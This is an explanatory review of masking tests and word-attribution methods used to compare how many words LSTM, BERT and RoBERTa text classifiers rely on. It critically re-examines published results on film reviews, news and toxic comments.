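# How Many Words Text Classifiers Rely On: Masking Tests in Transformer and Recurrent Models

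## Text classifiers, cues and the masking test

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filtering (spam or not spam) and sentiment analysis (positive or negative). Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. Many are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and inspecting these does not reveal which words led to a given answer. A masking test is a way to find out. The experimenter hides some of the words, usually by replacing each with a placeholder, and records how the classifier's output changes.

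In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used such a test to compare BERT, a transformer, with an LSTM, a recurrent network. When they hid the most important words in film reviews, accuracy fell more slowly for BERT than for the LSTM. They inferred that BERT relies on more keywords. They also thought the result fitted BERT's training, in which the model learns to predict hidden words and so might become robust to missing ones. Both interpretations are plausible, but the measurement alone doesn't establish either.

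*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses a very short film review as an illustration: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Two words, *great* and *liked*, mark it as positive. Each is a potential cue, meaning a word or other input feature whose presence affects the classifier's output. A keyword is a cue that is a single word. A cue can also be a combination, as in an example from *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) of a hand-written rule that treats *love* as positive unless *don't* comes before it. If someone hides *great* in the film review, the second sentence is still enough to show that the review is positive. This redundancy, where one text contains several cues for the same class, causes much of the difficulty in counting cues.

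### How an LSTM and a transformer process a text

Both kinds of network first split the text into tokens and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In an LSTM classifier, a token is often a whole word or punctuation mark, which gives the review ten tokens. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 subword tokens, so a rare word may become several tokens. The number of tokens in the same review can therefore differ between models, and masking ten tokens doesn't necessarily mask ten words.

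An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time. After each token it computes a new hidden state, a vector that depends on the current token and the previous hidden state. The final hidden state represents the whole text, and a final layer turns it into a probability for each class. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the hidden state in simple recurrent networks tends to hold mostly recent information. The LSTM counters this with a second vector, the context, and with gates, which are learned filters that erase old information from the context, add new information to it and select what passes into the hidden state. In the review, information from *great* must last through six more updates to affect the decision, while information from *liked* must last through only two. Many classifiers reduce this imbalance by running a second LSTM backward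 through the text and joining the two final states.

A transformer has no such chain. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced recurrence with self-attention, which computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with keys of dimension d, the whole step is

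softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

In a transformer, every token can draw on every other in a single step, whereas in a recurrent network the path between two tokens grows with the distance between them. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds information about position to each token's vector. The architecture makes it easy to combine distant words, but it doesn't determine how many cues a trained transformer uses. That depends on the weights set in training, and the trained model could still rely almost entirely on one word.

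BERT is a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, used about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and the English Wikipedia. Masked-language-model pretraining picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a special mask token, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage follows another. The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained parameters, adds an output layer and continues training on labelled examples of the task. For classification, the output layer takes its input from the final vector of a special token at the front of the text. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes an hour or less on a single specialised processor, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language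 Models*, note that reasonable accuracy usually requires only minimal changes to the pretrained parameters. A fine-tuned BERT is therefore likely to stay fairly close to the pretrained network, which learned to predict masked words.

RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's basic architecture but changes the training. It uses about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trains in larger batches, enlarges the subword vocabulary to 50,000 and drops the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. It also draws new masks each time a text appears in training. BERT's original training used ten masked versions of each text over forty passes through the data, so each version appeared four times.

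Yang and colleagues trained their LSTMs from random weights but fine-tuned a pretrained BERT. Because the two kinds of classifier differ in both architecture and pretraining, a gap between them could come from either.

### What an attribution method produces

To find the important words to mask, an experimenter uses an attribution method, which gives each input word a score meant to measure its contribution to one particular prediction. In the short review, *great* and *liked* should score high, and *it* and *the* should score near zero.

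The common methods score words in different ways. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words masked, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a word's average contribution across different combinations of the other words. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each word's input vector, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in that vector. Integrated gradients averages these derivatives along a straight path from an empty baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and uses the drop in output as its score.

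Where a model adds up word weights, leave-one-out and SHAP both recover those weights, but their scores can differ when words are redundant. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for positive whenever a text contains *great* or *liked*, and 0 otherwise. If a text contains both, masking either word alone doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. SHAP gives each a half, because each word changes the output when the other is absent. Neither score is a mistake, since the methods measure different things. But a masking test that ranked words by leave-one-out would have no reason to mask these two before *movie*, which also scores zero.

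A good ranking needs faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Madsen and colleagues compared four attribution methods on eight datasets, with an LSTM classifier and with RoBERTa, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. So a method may rank words well for one architecture and badly for another, which can make the second classifier look harder to disturb by masking than it is.

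### The steps of a masking test

The procedure of Yang and colleagues is typical:

1. Run the classifier on a text and record its prediction. They kept only texts that the classifier got right, so accuracy starts at 100%.
2. Score the words with an attribution method and rank them.
3. Mask the k highest-ranked words, which is top-k masking.
4. Run the classifier again on the masked text, without any further training.
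5. Repeat this over many texts and average. They used samples of 1,000 texts with k set to 1, 5, 10 and 15, and reported the share of texts that the classifier now got wrong, under the name delta accuracy.

Suppose the classifier predicts that the short review is positive, and the attribution method ranks *great* first. With k = 1, the experimenter masks *great*, and the classifier might still predict positive because *liked* remains. With k = 2, the experimenter masks both words, and the prediction may change. A single text provides little evidence, but the experimenter can plot accuracy over a thousand texts against the number of masked words.

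Masking any words damages a text, so experimenters usually compare the curve with a random-masking baseline, the change in output when they mask the same number of words at random. If top-k masking changes the output no more than random masking does, the test has not shown that the ranking identifies words the classifier depends on. The baseline also helps to show when a curve is flat because the classifier's output changes little whichever words are masked.

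Studies run the test differently. Madsen and colleagues replace words with a mask token instead of deleting them, because deletion shortens the text and length itself carries information. They mask in steps of 10% of the tokens rather than a fixed number. The choice matters because ten words are about half of an average sentence in SST, a standard set of short film-review sentences, but under 6% of an average review in IMDB, a set of longer ones. Other studies record the fall in predicted probability instead of changed answers and average it over successive removals, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

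A changed prediction can also reflect the unfamiliarity of the masked text rather than the loss of a cue. A text with fifteen masked words can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, which makes the classifier's behaviour hard to predict. BERT's pretraining included the mask token, but an LSTM trained from scratch may have had no placeholders in its training data.

### Three meanings of "how many cues"

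Even with a perfect masking test, "relies on more keywords" could mean at least three things. It could refer to the fewest words whose removal changes the prediction, the fewest words that suffice for the prediction when all others are hidden, or how widely importance is spread over the words of the text. For the classifier that looks for *great* or *liked*, both words must be removed from the short review to change the prediction, either word alone suffices for it, and importance is spread evenly over the two.

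Top-k masking bears most directly on removal, but even there it gives only an upper limit. If masking the top eight words changes the prediction, masking three better-chosen words might have changed it too. Spread is harder to measure because it depends on the attribution method as well as the classifier. Madsen and colleagues found that attention weights, read as importance scores, were concentrated on far fewer words than gradient-based scores were.

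An additive model shows how the meanings can differ even when the scores are exactly right. The model gives each word a weight, adds the weights of the visible words to a fixed number called the bias, and answers "positive" if the total exceeds zero. A masked word contributes nothing. The margin is the total before any masking, which is the distance from zero, where the answer changes.

| Words and weights | Bias | Margin | Fewest words to remove | Fewest words that suffice | Spread of importance |
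|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word of weight 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | All on one word |
| Six words of weight 1 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 1 | Even over six |
| Six words of weight 1 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | Even over six |
| Three words of weight 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | Even over three |

If a classifier relies on a single word of weight 6, removing that word leaves only the negative bias and the answer flips. With six words of weight 1 and a bias of −0.5, five removals still leave a total of 0.5, so all six must go. With a bias of −3.5, the third removal brings the total down to −0.5 and flips the answer. These two six-word classifiers have the same cues and weights and differ only in margin. A top-3 masking test would flip only the one with the bias of −3.5, and a reader might conclude that the other relies on more keywords. The test can also hide a real difference in the number of cues. The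 models in the last two rows of the table both need three removals, although one has twice as many cues as the other.

When all the weights are equal, the number of removals is the margin divided by the weight of one word, rounded up. The number of removals plus the number of words that suffice equals the number of cues plus one. With the same cues, a wider margin therefore means more removals and fewer words that suffice. The classifier with a bias of −0.5 depends on more words than its neighbour if we count the words that must be removed (six), but on fewer if we count the words that suffice (one).

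Real texts also contain opposing cues, which reduce the classifier's margin. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on logistic regression gives the example of a mixed film review with three positive words, two negative ones and a few other features. The weighted total is 0.833, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the review is positive. Each positive word has a weight of 2.5, so masking any one of the three lowers the total to about −1.67 and the probability to 16%. The prediction becomes negative even though two positive words remain.

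The experimenter cannot correct for the margin by reading it off the classifier's output probability. If the six weights of 1 and the bias of −0.5 all shrink to a tenth of their size, the probability of "positive" falls from over 99% to about 63%, but the experimenter still has to remove all six words. The number of words to remove depends on the margin relative to the effect of a typical word, and an LSTM and a BERT classifier may differ in both.

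## Masking the top-ranked words in LSTM and BERT classifiers

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced an attribution method called MASE (model-agnostic saliency estimation). Their comparison of BERT with the LSTM is a by-product, because they masked the top-ranked words mainly to test whether MASE ranked words better than several older methods. Comparing attribution methods only requires keeping the classifier the same. Comparing classifiers is harder, because text length, accuracy and ranking quality can all differ between the two models.

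### How MASE ranks words

Methods such as LIME hide whole words. Yang and colleagues object that the scores then depend on the choice of placeholder, and that a text with hidden words may no longer resemble the original to the classifier. MASE makes a much smaller change. It multiplies each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the classifier, by a random number close to 1. The vector becomes slightly longer or shorter but keeps its direction.

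Let zᵢ be the amount by which the multiplier for word i differs from 1, and let Δ be the resulting change in the predicted probability. MASE draws multipliers for all n words at once, runs the classifier, records Δ and repeats this 1,000 times. It then finds the scores g₁ to gₙ for which the sum

g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + gₙzₙ

comes closest to Δ on average, by least squares. If the noise is independent from word to word and has variance σ², the solution is

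gᵢ = E[Δ·zᵢ] / σ²,

where E is the average over the random draws. Suppose that stretching the vector for *great* by 10% raises the probability of "positive" by 0.02, and that shrinking it by 10% lowers the probability by the same amount. Then *great* scores 0.2. A variant called MASE_Sparse limits the total size of the scores, on the assumption that only a few words matter.

As the noise gets smaller, the score approaches the derivative of the output with respect to the word's multiplier. MASE therefore measures much the same thing as a gradient method, although it needs only the embeddings and the output.

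Yang and colleagues prove that these scores minimise "infidelity", the average squared gap between the output changes the scores predict and the actual changes. The proof applies to the small changes that MASE makes, whereas masking removes a word's content. If two strong words are redundant, MASE can score both too low, as leave-one-out does, because stretching either one slightly changes almost nothing. The scores can therefore minimise infidelity and still miss the words whose masking would do the most damage.

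### The experiment and its results

The researchers used two datasets: IMDB, with 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Reuters, with 11,228 news reports on 46 topics. The LSTM was 81.0% accurate on IMDB and 84.2% accurate on Reuters, and BERT was 89.3% accurate on IMDB. Besides MASE, the researchers ranked words with LIME, SHAP, permutation importance (which repeatedly shuffles the input) and the length of each word's gradient vector. They also ranked words randomly.

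Yang and colleagues define delta accuracy as |CC − MC| / CC, where CC is the number of texts the classifier got right before masking and MC is the number of those it gets wrong afterwards. The formula as written doesn't give the figures in their tables. If 95 of 1,000 texts become misclassified, it yields 0.905, but they report 0.095 and explain it as 9.5% of the texts being wrong. The reported figures must be MC / CC, which the tables below show as percentages.

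IMDB, share of texts misclassified after masking (%):

| Ranking | LSTM, top 1 | LSTM, top 5 | LSTM, top 10 | LSTM, top 15 | BERT, top 1 | BERT, top 5 | BERT, top 10 | BERT, top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| LIME | 7.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| SHAP | 17.8 | 66.3 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 21.9 |
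| Permutation | 5.3 | 10.3 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradient | 3.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 36.7 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| MASE | 17.4 | 64.6 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 5.2 | 21.6 | 32.2 | 39.6 |
| MASE_Sparse | 17.1 | 64.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 5.4 | 23.0 | 32.2 | 39.0 |

Reuters, share of texts misclassified after masking (%):

| Ranking | LSTM, top 1 | LSTM, top 5 | LSTM, top 10 | LSTM, top 15 | BERT, top 1 | BERT, top 5 | BERT, top 10 | BERT, top 15 |
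|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.8 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| LIME | 1.6 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| SHAP | 2.8 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 28.4 | 35.6 |
| Permutation | 1.8 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Gradient | 8.8 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| MASE | 9.5 | 48.1 | 73.2 | 84.1 | 6.1 | 25.6 | 35.8 | 40.9 |
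| MASE_Sparse | 10.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 | 69.3 | 5.8 | 25.1 | 36.2 | 40.2 |

The inference about keywords comes from results like those for MASE on IMDB. Masking the top 10 words eliminated 81.7% of the LSTM's correct answers but only 32.2% of BERT's. Masking the top 15 eliminated 87.6% and 39.6%.

Yang and colleagues also print a margin of error beside every number but don't define it. For LIME, MASE and MASE_Sparse on IMDB, all twelve margins for BERT match those for the LSTM to three decimal places. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a copying error seems the most probable explanation. I would not use these margins to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

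### Random masking and text length

BERT also did better when the masked words were random. With 15 random words masked on IMDB, the LSTM lost 15.8% of its correct answers and BERT lost 4.7%, a 3.4-fold gap. For MASE's top 15 words the gap was 2.2-fold, but this may understate BERT's advantage on important words, because the LSTM had already lost 87.6% of its correct answers and could not lose many more. One way to allow for this ceiling is to convert each share of correct answers lost, p, into −ln(1 − p), which has no upper limit. The gaps are then 3.6-fold for random words and 4.1-fold for MASE's. With five words masked, where the ceiling matters less, the unconverted gaps are 2.7-fold for random words and 3.0-fold for MASE's.

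BERT's advantage over the LSTM is nearly as large when masking random words as when masking top-ranked ones. This doesn't refute the keyword interpretation, since a classifier with many redundant cues would also tend to withstand random masking. But a much simpler explanation is that masking 15 words may have hidden a larger share of the LSTM's text.

Yang and colleagues fixed the LSTM's input at 80 words but give no input length for BERT, which can take up to 512 tokens. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) gives the average length of an IMDB review as 268 words. Fifteen words are 19% of an 80-word text but under 6% of a 268-word one, a ratio of 3.4, which is the same as the gap under random masking. The exact match is probably luck, but a difference in input length could account for the whole gap.

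Length would affect the top-ranked words too. A full review contains more opinion words than an 80-word piece of it, so more of them remain after 15 are removed. In an additive model with equal weights and a small bias, a text with three times as many supporting words needs about three times as many removals, even if the classifier is the same. Words in a longer text are also harder to rank, because the same 1,000 evaluations must score more of them. Yang and colleagues report that their results still changed noticeably over the first 1,500 perturbations, which suggests that 1,000 evaluations may have been too few for stable rankings.

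### The influence of the ranking method

The order of the two classifiers reverses with SHAP on Reuters. Masking SHAP's top 10 words removed 15.0% of the LSTM's correct answers and 28.4% of BERT's. By the reasoning Yang and colleagues apply to IMDB, the LSTM would rely on more keywords than BERT.

The LSTM's other results on Reuters point to a different explanation. The same LSTM lost 73.2% of its answers when the 10 words MASE ranked highest in each text were masked, so SHAP had missed most of the words that mattered. SHAP's ranking did only slightly better than a random order, for which the loss was 9.9%. Across the methods, the LSTM's loss at 10 words ranged from 11.9% to 73.2%, a wider gap than the one between the LSTM (73.2%) and BERT (35.8%) under MASE.

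Some of the variation between methods has to do with opposing cues, which are words that push the prediction towards the opposite class. If every word were masked, all reviews would look alike to a two-class classifier, and we would expect it to get about half of a balanced sample wrong. Yet masking SHAP's top 15 words turned 96.9% of the LSTM's answers on IMDB wrong, so the remaining words must often have been opposing cues. Yang and colleagues expected this, since masking the most positive words in a positive review leaves the negative ones in place. The gradient ranking doesn't separate supporting words from opposing ones, because it uses the length of a vector, which is never negative. Masking an opposing word strengthens the prediction, which may be why masking the gradient ranking's top 15 words turned only 36.7% of the LSTM's answers wrong. A high delta accuracy can therefore reflect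 many opposing cues rather than few supporting ones.

It is fairer to compare the classifiers using the most damaging ranking for each. With the top 10 words masked on IMDB, the figures are 89.5% for the LSTM (SHAP) and 32.2% for BERT (MASE). On Reuters, they are 73.2% and 36.2%. BERT still holds up better, but it is unknown how much more damage a better ranking would have done to it.

### Accuracy, training and missing details

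The classifiers differed in both accuracy and length. An LSTM that gets 19% of reviews wrong probably has narrow margins on many of the reviews it gets right, so those answers are easy to change no matter how many cues it uses. Selecting only correctly classified texts doesn't remove this difference.

The LSTM that Yang and colleagues tested was also weak for an LSTM. Chen and Ji's LSTM reached 88.4% on IMDB with inputs of 250 words, close to the 89.3% that Yang and colleagues report for BERT. Apart from input length, one likely reason Chen and Ji's LSTM did better is that it started from pretrained word vectors, while the other had to learn word meanings from the labelled texts.

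Yang and colleagues list BERT only with IMDB when describing their datasets and models, and give no accuracy for BERT on Reuters, but they report a full set of results for that combination. They also write that they excluded SHAP from the BERT experiments because the original SHAP paper doesn't support it, and then report SHAP scores for BERT on both datasets. The reversal on Reuters depends on these figures, so it is a useful warning about rankings but poor evidence about BERT. They also don't specify which placeholder replaced the masked words, or whether "word" means a whole word or a subword token for BERT.

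### Other comparisons on long reviews

Four studies from 2020 and 2021 removed top-ranked words from the inputs to both LSTM and BERT classifiers. All four gave the LSTM pretrained word vectors, which reduces the difference in pretraining between the two models, but only BERT's whole network was pretrained.

Chen and Ji deleted the five words ranked highest by LIME or by SampleShapley, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. They cut or padded IMDB reviews to 250 words and list no separate length for BERT. With LIME, the probability fell by 14.3 percentage points for the LSTM and 10.6 for BERT. With SampleShapley, it fell by 15.8 and 13.0. The LSTM's fall was still larger, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3.

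*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also tested word deletion on closely matched classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM with 89% accuracy on IMDB and a BERT with 92%. The researchers deleted up to 20 words one after another from 1,000 texts and measured how much of the prediction score remained, with lower figures meaning more damage. BERT kept more of its score under all seven ranking methods. Leave-one-out, the most damaging method, left BERT with 0.531 and the LSTM with 0.440, while integrated gradients left them with 0.689 and 0.538. The difference between these two methods for BERT was 0.158, slightly more than the largest difference between the two classifiers under any one method.

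The same experiment suggests a possible reason why some methods rank BERT's words badly. One method hides random sets of words, by default about half of the text each time. When the researchers made it hide only 5%, BERT's score fell from 0.598 to 0.527, which means the ranking improved. LIME's copies also tend to hide many words at once, and the remaining text may reveal little about how the classifier behaves on text close to the original.

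LIME's weakness with BERT is most visible in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* by Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020). They deleted the top 20% of words instead of a fixed number, which makes text length less of a problem. On IMDB, deleting LIME's top words lowered the predicted probability by 0.764 for the LSTM but only 0.060 for BERT, a thirteen-fold difference. Their own method, HEDGE, repeatedly splits a text where its parts interact least. It produced the largest drops for both classifiers, 0.783 for the LSTM and 0.411 for BERT, which reduced the difference to 1.9-fold.

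I think this is the best top-k evidence that BERT withstands the loss of important words better than the LSTM does on long reviews. The gap holds under all seven methods applied to both models, and the accuracies were fairly close, at 87.0% and 93.0%. However, even HEDGE may rank words less well for BERT.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% and calculated the area under the performance curve. A small area means performance collapses early. On film reviews averaging 835 tokens, the lowest area was 35.9 for the LSTM and 49.1 for BERT. The LSTM's curve also began much lower, at an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of 0.567 against 0.856 for BERT, so the difference in area is weak evidence in BERT's favour. Masking in random order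 gave an area of 49.3, almost the same as BERT's lowest. Atanasova and colleagues give a single random figure per dataset and don't specify which classifier it belongs to. If it applies to BERT, no method found an order of words that was clearly worse for BERT than chance, and the test doesn't show how many keywords BERT used.

### Short texts

BERT's advantage mostly disappears on shorter texts. Chen and Ji ran their five-word deletion on seven datasets, which the table lists in order of text length, longest first. The datasets cover film reviews, business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News), subjective and objective sentences (Subj) and question types (TREC). SST-1 has the same kind of film-review sentences as SST-2, but with five classes instead of two. The figures are average falls in predicted probability, in percentage points.

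| Dataset | Average length (words) | LSTM, LIME | BERT, LIME | LSTM, SampleShapley | BERT, SampleShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 268 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| Yelp | 138 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| AG News | 32 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Subj | 23 | 9.7 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 33.2 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 22.4 | 43.2 |
| SST-1 | 18 | 8.8 | 36.0 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| TREC | 10 | 12.0 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 57.7 |

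On the four datasets with the shortest texts, BERT's performance fell more than the LSTM's under both methods, by up to five times as much. If a slower decline means that a model relies on more keywords, then BERT relies on more keywords than the LSTM in long reviews but fewer in short sentences, so these results don't support a general claim about the two architectures.

The short-text figures are also hard to interpret, because a fall in probability depends on the classifier's initial confidence. The LSTM was right only 44% of the time on SST-1, so it may not have been confident even before words were deleted. Low confidence is a less convincing explanation for TREC, where the LSTM's accuracy was 90%. Deleting five words from a ten-word question lowered the LSTM's probability by only 12 points, which is odd unless the rankings were poor or it stays confident whatever the input.

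The other two studies with short texts don't reproduce the reversal. When Chen and colleagues deleted the top 20% of words on SST-2, the falls under HEDGE were almost equal, at 0.458 for the LSTM and 0.479 for BERT. When they replaced the words with padding and took the logarithm of the probability ratio, BERT's drop was nearly twice the LSTM's (0.862 against 0.466), so the choice of scale and placeholder affects the comparison. Atanasova and colleagues also found the two classifiers nearly equal, with lowest areas of 37.1 for BERT and 38.0 for the LSTM on pairs of sentences, and 37.0 and 36.8 on tweets.

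Even the two papers by Chen and Ji, which both used LIME on SST-2, disagree about which classifier's probability falls more. In the word-mask study, deleting LIME's top five words lowered the LSTM's probability by 17 points and BERT's by 36. In the study with Zheng, deleting LIME's top 20%, about four words of an average sentence, lowered the LSTM's by 44 points and BERT's by 13. The classifiers had similar designs and almost the same accuracy in both papers. I can't tell what caused the disagreement, but differences in set-up evidently can reverse the result.

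### Changing the number of cues within one architecture

Chen and Ji mainly wanted to train classifiers that depend on fewer, more meaningful words. Their method, VMASK, inserts a layer that learns how much of each word in the vocabulary to pass on to the rest of the network. It also adds a term to the training objective that discourages the layer from passing on unnecessary information.

Chen and Ji then kept only the words with the highest learned importance and checked whether the classifier gave the same answer as for the full text. For the LSTM, two words were enough to reproduce about 80% of the answers, even on IMDB. BERT gave its original answer less often, and they suggest that it "tends to use larger context". This test measures which words suffice for a prediction, so it supports the keyword interpretation in a different way from top-k masking. But it covers only classifiers with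 the extra layer, and a two-word review is an unusual input for any model. It also ranks words by their importance across the whole dataset, which may suit BERT badly if a word's role in BERT depends more on its neighbours.

VMASK also changed how much an ordinary top-k test affected BERT. On SST-2, deleting LIME's top five words lowered the predicted probability by 35.9 points for the standard BERT and by 46.9 points for the version with VMASK. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 92.25% and 92.26%. Both versions used the same pretrained transformer, so the 11-point difference came from the added layer and the way Chen and Ji trained the classifier.

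## How many words must be removed or replaced to change a prediction

In top-k masking, the experimenter chooses the number of words to mask in advance and counts the predictions that change. The experimenter can instead mask words one at a time, most important first, until the predicted class changes. The flip fraction is the share of the text's words masked by that point. For example, if the ten-token film review is still classified as positive with *great* masked, but as negative once *liked* is masked too, its flip fraction is 0.2. Unlike a fixed number of words, a share accounts for differences in text length.

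*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, still lists the average flip fraction as a standard measure of faithfulness, where lower is better. This makes sense for comparing word rankings on one classifier, but when comparing classifiers, a lower value could also mean that one relies on fewer cues or makes its predictions by a narrower margin. The result also depends on how much text is removed at each step. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), for example, removed 5% at a time to save computation.

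*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) tested recurrent networks, BERT and simpler networks, and found that BERT needed the largest share of its words removed before its prediction changed. That agrees with the keyword interpretation, but the words were ranked by attention, which may be a poor guide to the words BERT relies on. When the researchers adjusted the attention weights with task-specific information, the other networks needed similar shares of words removed, and BERT still needed more.

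### Texts whose prediction never changes

For some texts the prediction stays the same even when every word is hidden. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined what these texts do to the average. They ranked tokens with integrated gradients and replaced the highest-ranked one with [UNK], the placeholder for unknown words, repeating this until the class changed. If a text has n tokens and the class changes after C replacements, its flip fraction is C/n. The fidelity of a classifier over K texts is

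fidelity = 1 − (1/K) · (C₁/n₁ + C₂/n₂ + … + C_K/n_K).

A text that never flips counts as 1, the maximum penalty, however good the ranking was.

If the additive model's bias is +0.5 instead of −0.5, its answer is "positive" even with no words visible. A positive text then has a flip fraction of 1 whether it contains one supporting word or six, so the measure reflects the classifier's default answer rather than the number of cues. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which tested BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), also notes that the flip fraction depends on any bias towards certain classes.

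Crothers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fragment of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which the classifier gives a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking *beautiful*, then *images*, then *solemn* lowers this to 97.6%, 96.4% and 71.7%. Masking *The* then raises it to 86.0%, and masking *and*, which leaves only *words*, raises it to 94.8%. The prediction never flips, even if the tokens are deleted instead of masked, so the text receives the maximum penalty although the three most important tokens were ranked first. The rebound would also lower the AOPC, because the later, nearly empty versions of the text reduce the average change.

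### Two transformers with very different scores

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews (SST-2), comments labelled as toxic or not (from Wikipedia and the Civil Comments dataset), and tweets about climate change. They used 200 texts for each combination of model and dataset. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns are derived from the published ones and give the average flip fraction for only the texts that flipped.

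| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never flip, BERT | Never flip, RoBERTa | Flip fraction of the rest, BERT | Flip fraction of the rest, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 24 | 29 |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 | 67 | 16 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 14 | 17 |
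| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 | 28 | 16 |

On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classify almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Crothers and colleagues take the scores to mean that, on average, 69.6% of the tokens must be masked to change BERT's prediction and 88.2% to change RoBERTa's. The RoBERTa figure is misleading because comments whose prediction never changed account for 86 of the 88.2 percentage points. The 28 comments whose prediction did change needed only 16% of their tokens masked, compared with 67% for BERT, so RoBERTa looks easier to change than BERT when only comments with changed predictions are counted.

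The task explains much of this. About 91% of the comments in the Wikipedia validation set are not toxic, and hiding words in a harmless comment should almost never make it toxic, although there are exceptions, such as removing *not* from "you are not stupid". Hiding the insult in a toxic comment can make it harmless. An ideal classifier would therefore change its prediction for roughly the 9% of comments that are toxic and keep it for the rest, which would give it a very low fidelity score.

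RoBERTa's prediction changed on 14% of comments, fairly close to this ideal, and BERT's changed on 91%. If the 200 comments had the same balance of classes as the validation set, BERT must have switched from harmless to toxic on about four comments in five. A likely reason is that BERT predicts "toxic" by default for text that is mostly [UNK], while RoBERTa predicts "harmless". These defaults have little to do with how many words the models use on ordinary comments.

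If two models as similar as BERT and RoBERTa can differ this much, a gap between an LSTM and BERT need not come from recurrence, attention or pretraining. Fine-tuning alone can change the score even more. When Crothers and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments plus texts altered to mislead it, its fidelity on unaltered comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on how they altered the texts. RoBERTa's rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9. On SST-2, the same method changed each model's score by less than five points. They also cite *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that the random starting weights affect such scores.

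### Masked texts and the training data

Crothers and colleagues suspected that masked texts are out-of-distribution. To check, they averaged each text's token vectors from the second-last layer and compared the averages for masked texts with the centre of the original dataset. The more tokens they masked, the further the texts moved from that centre. The averaged vectors also became more alike, as one would expect when the same placeholder fills more of each text.

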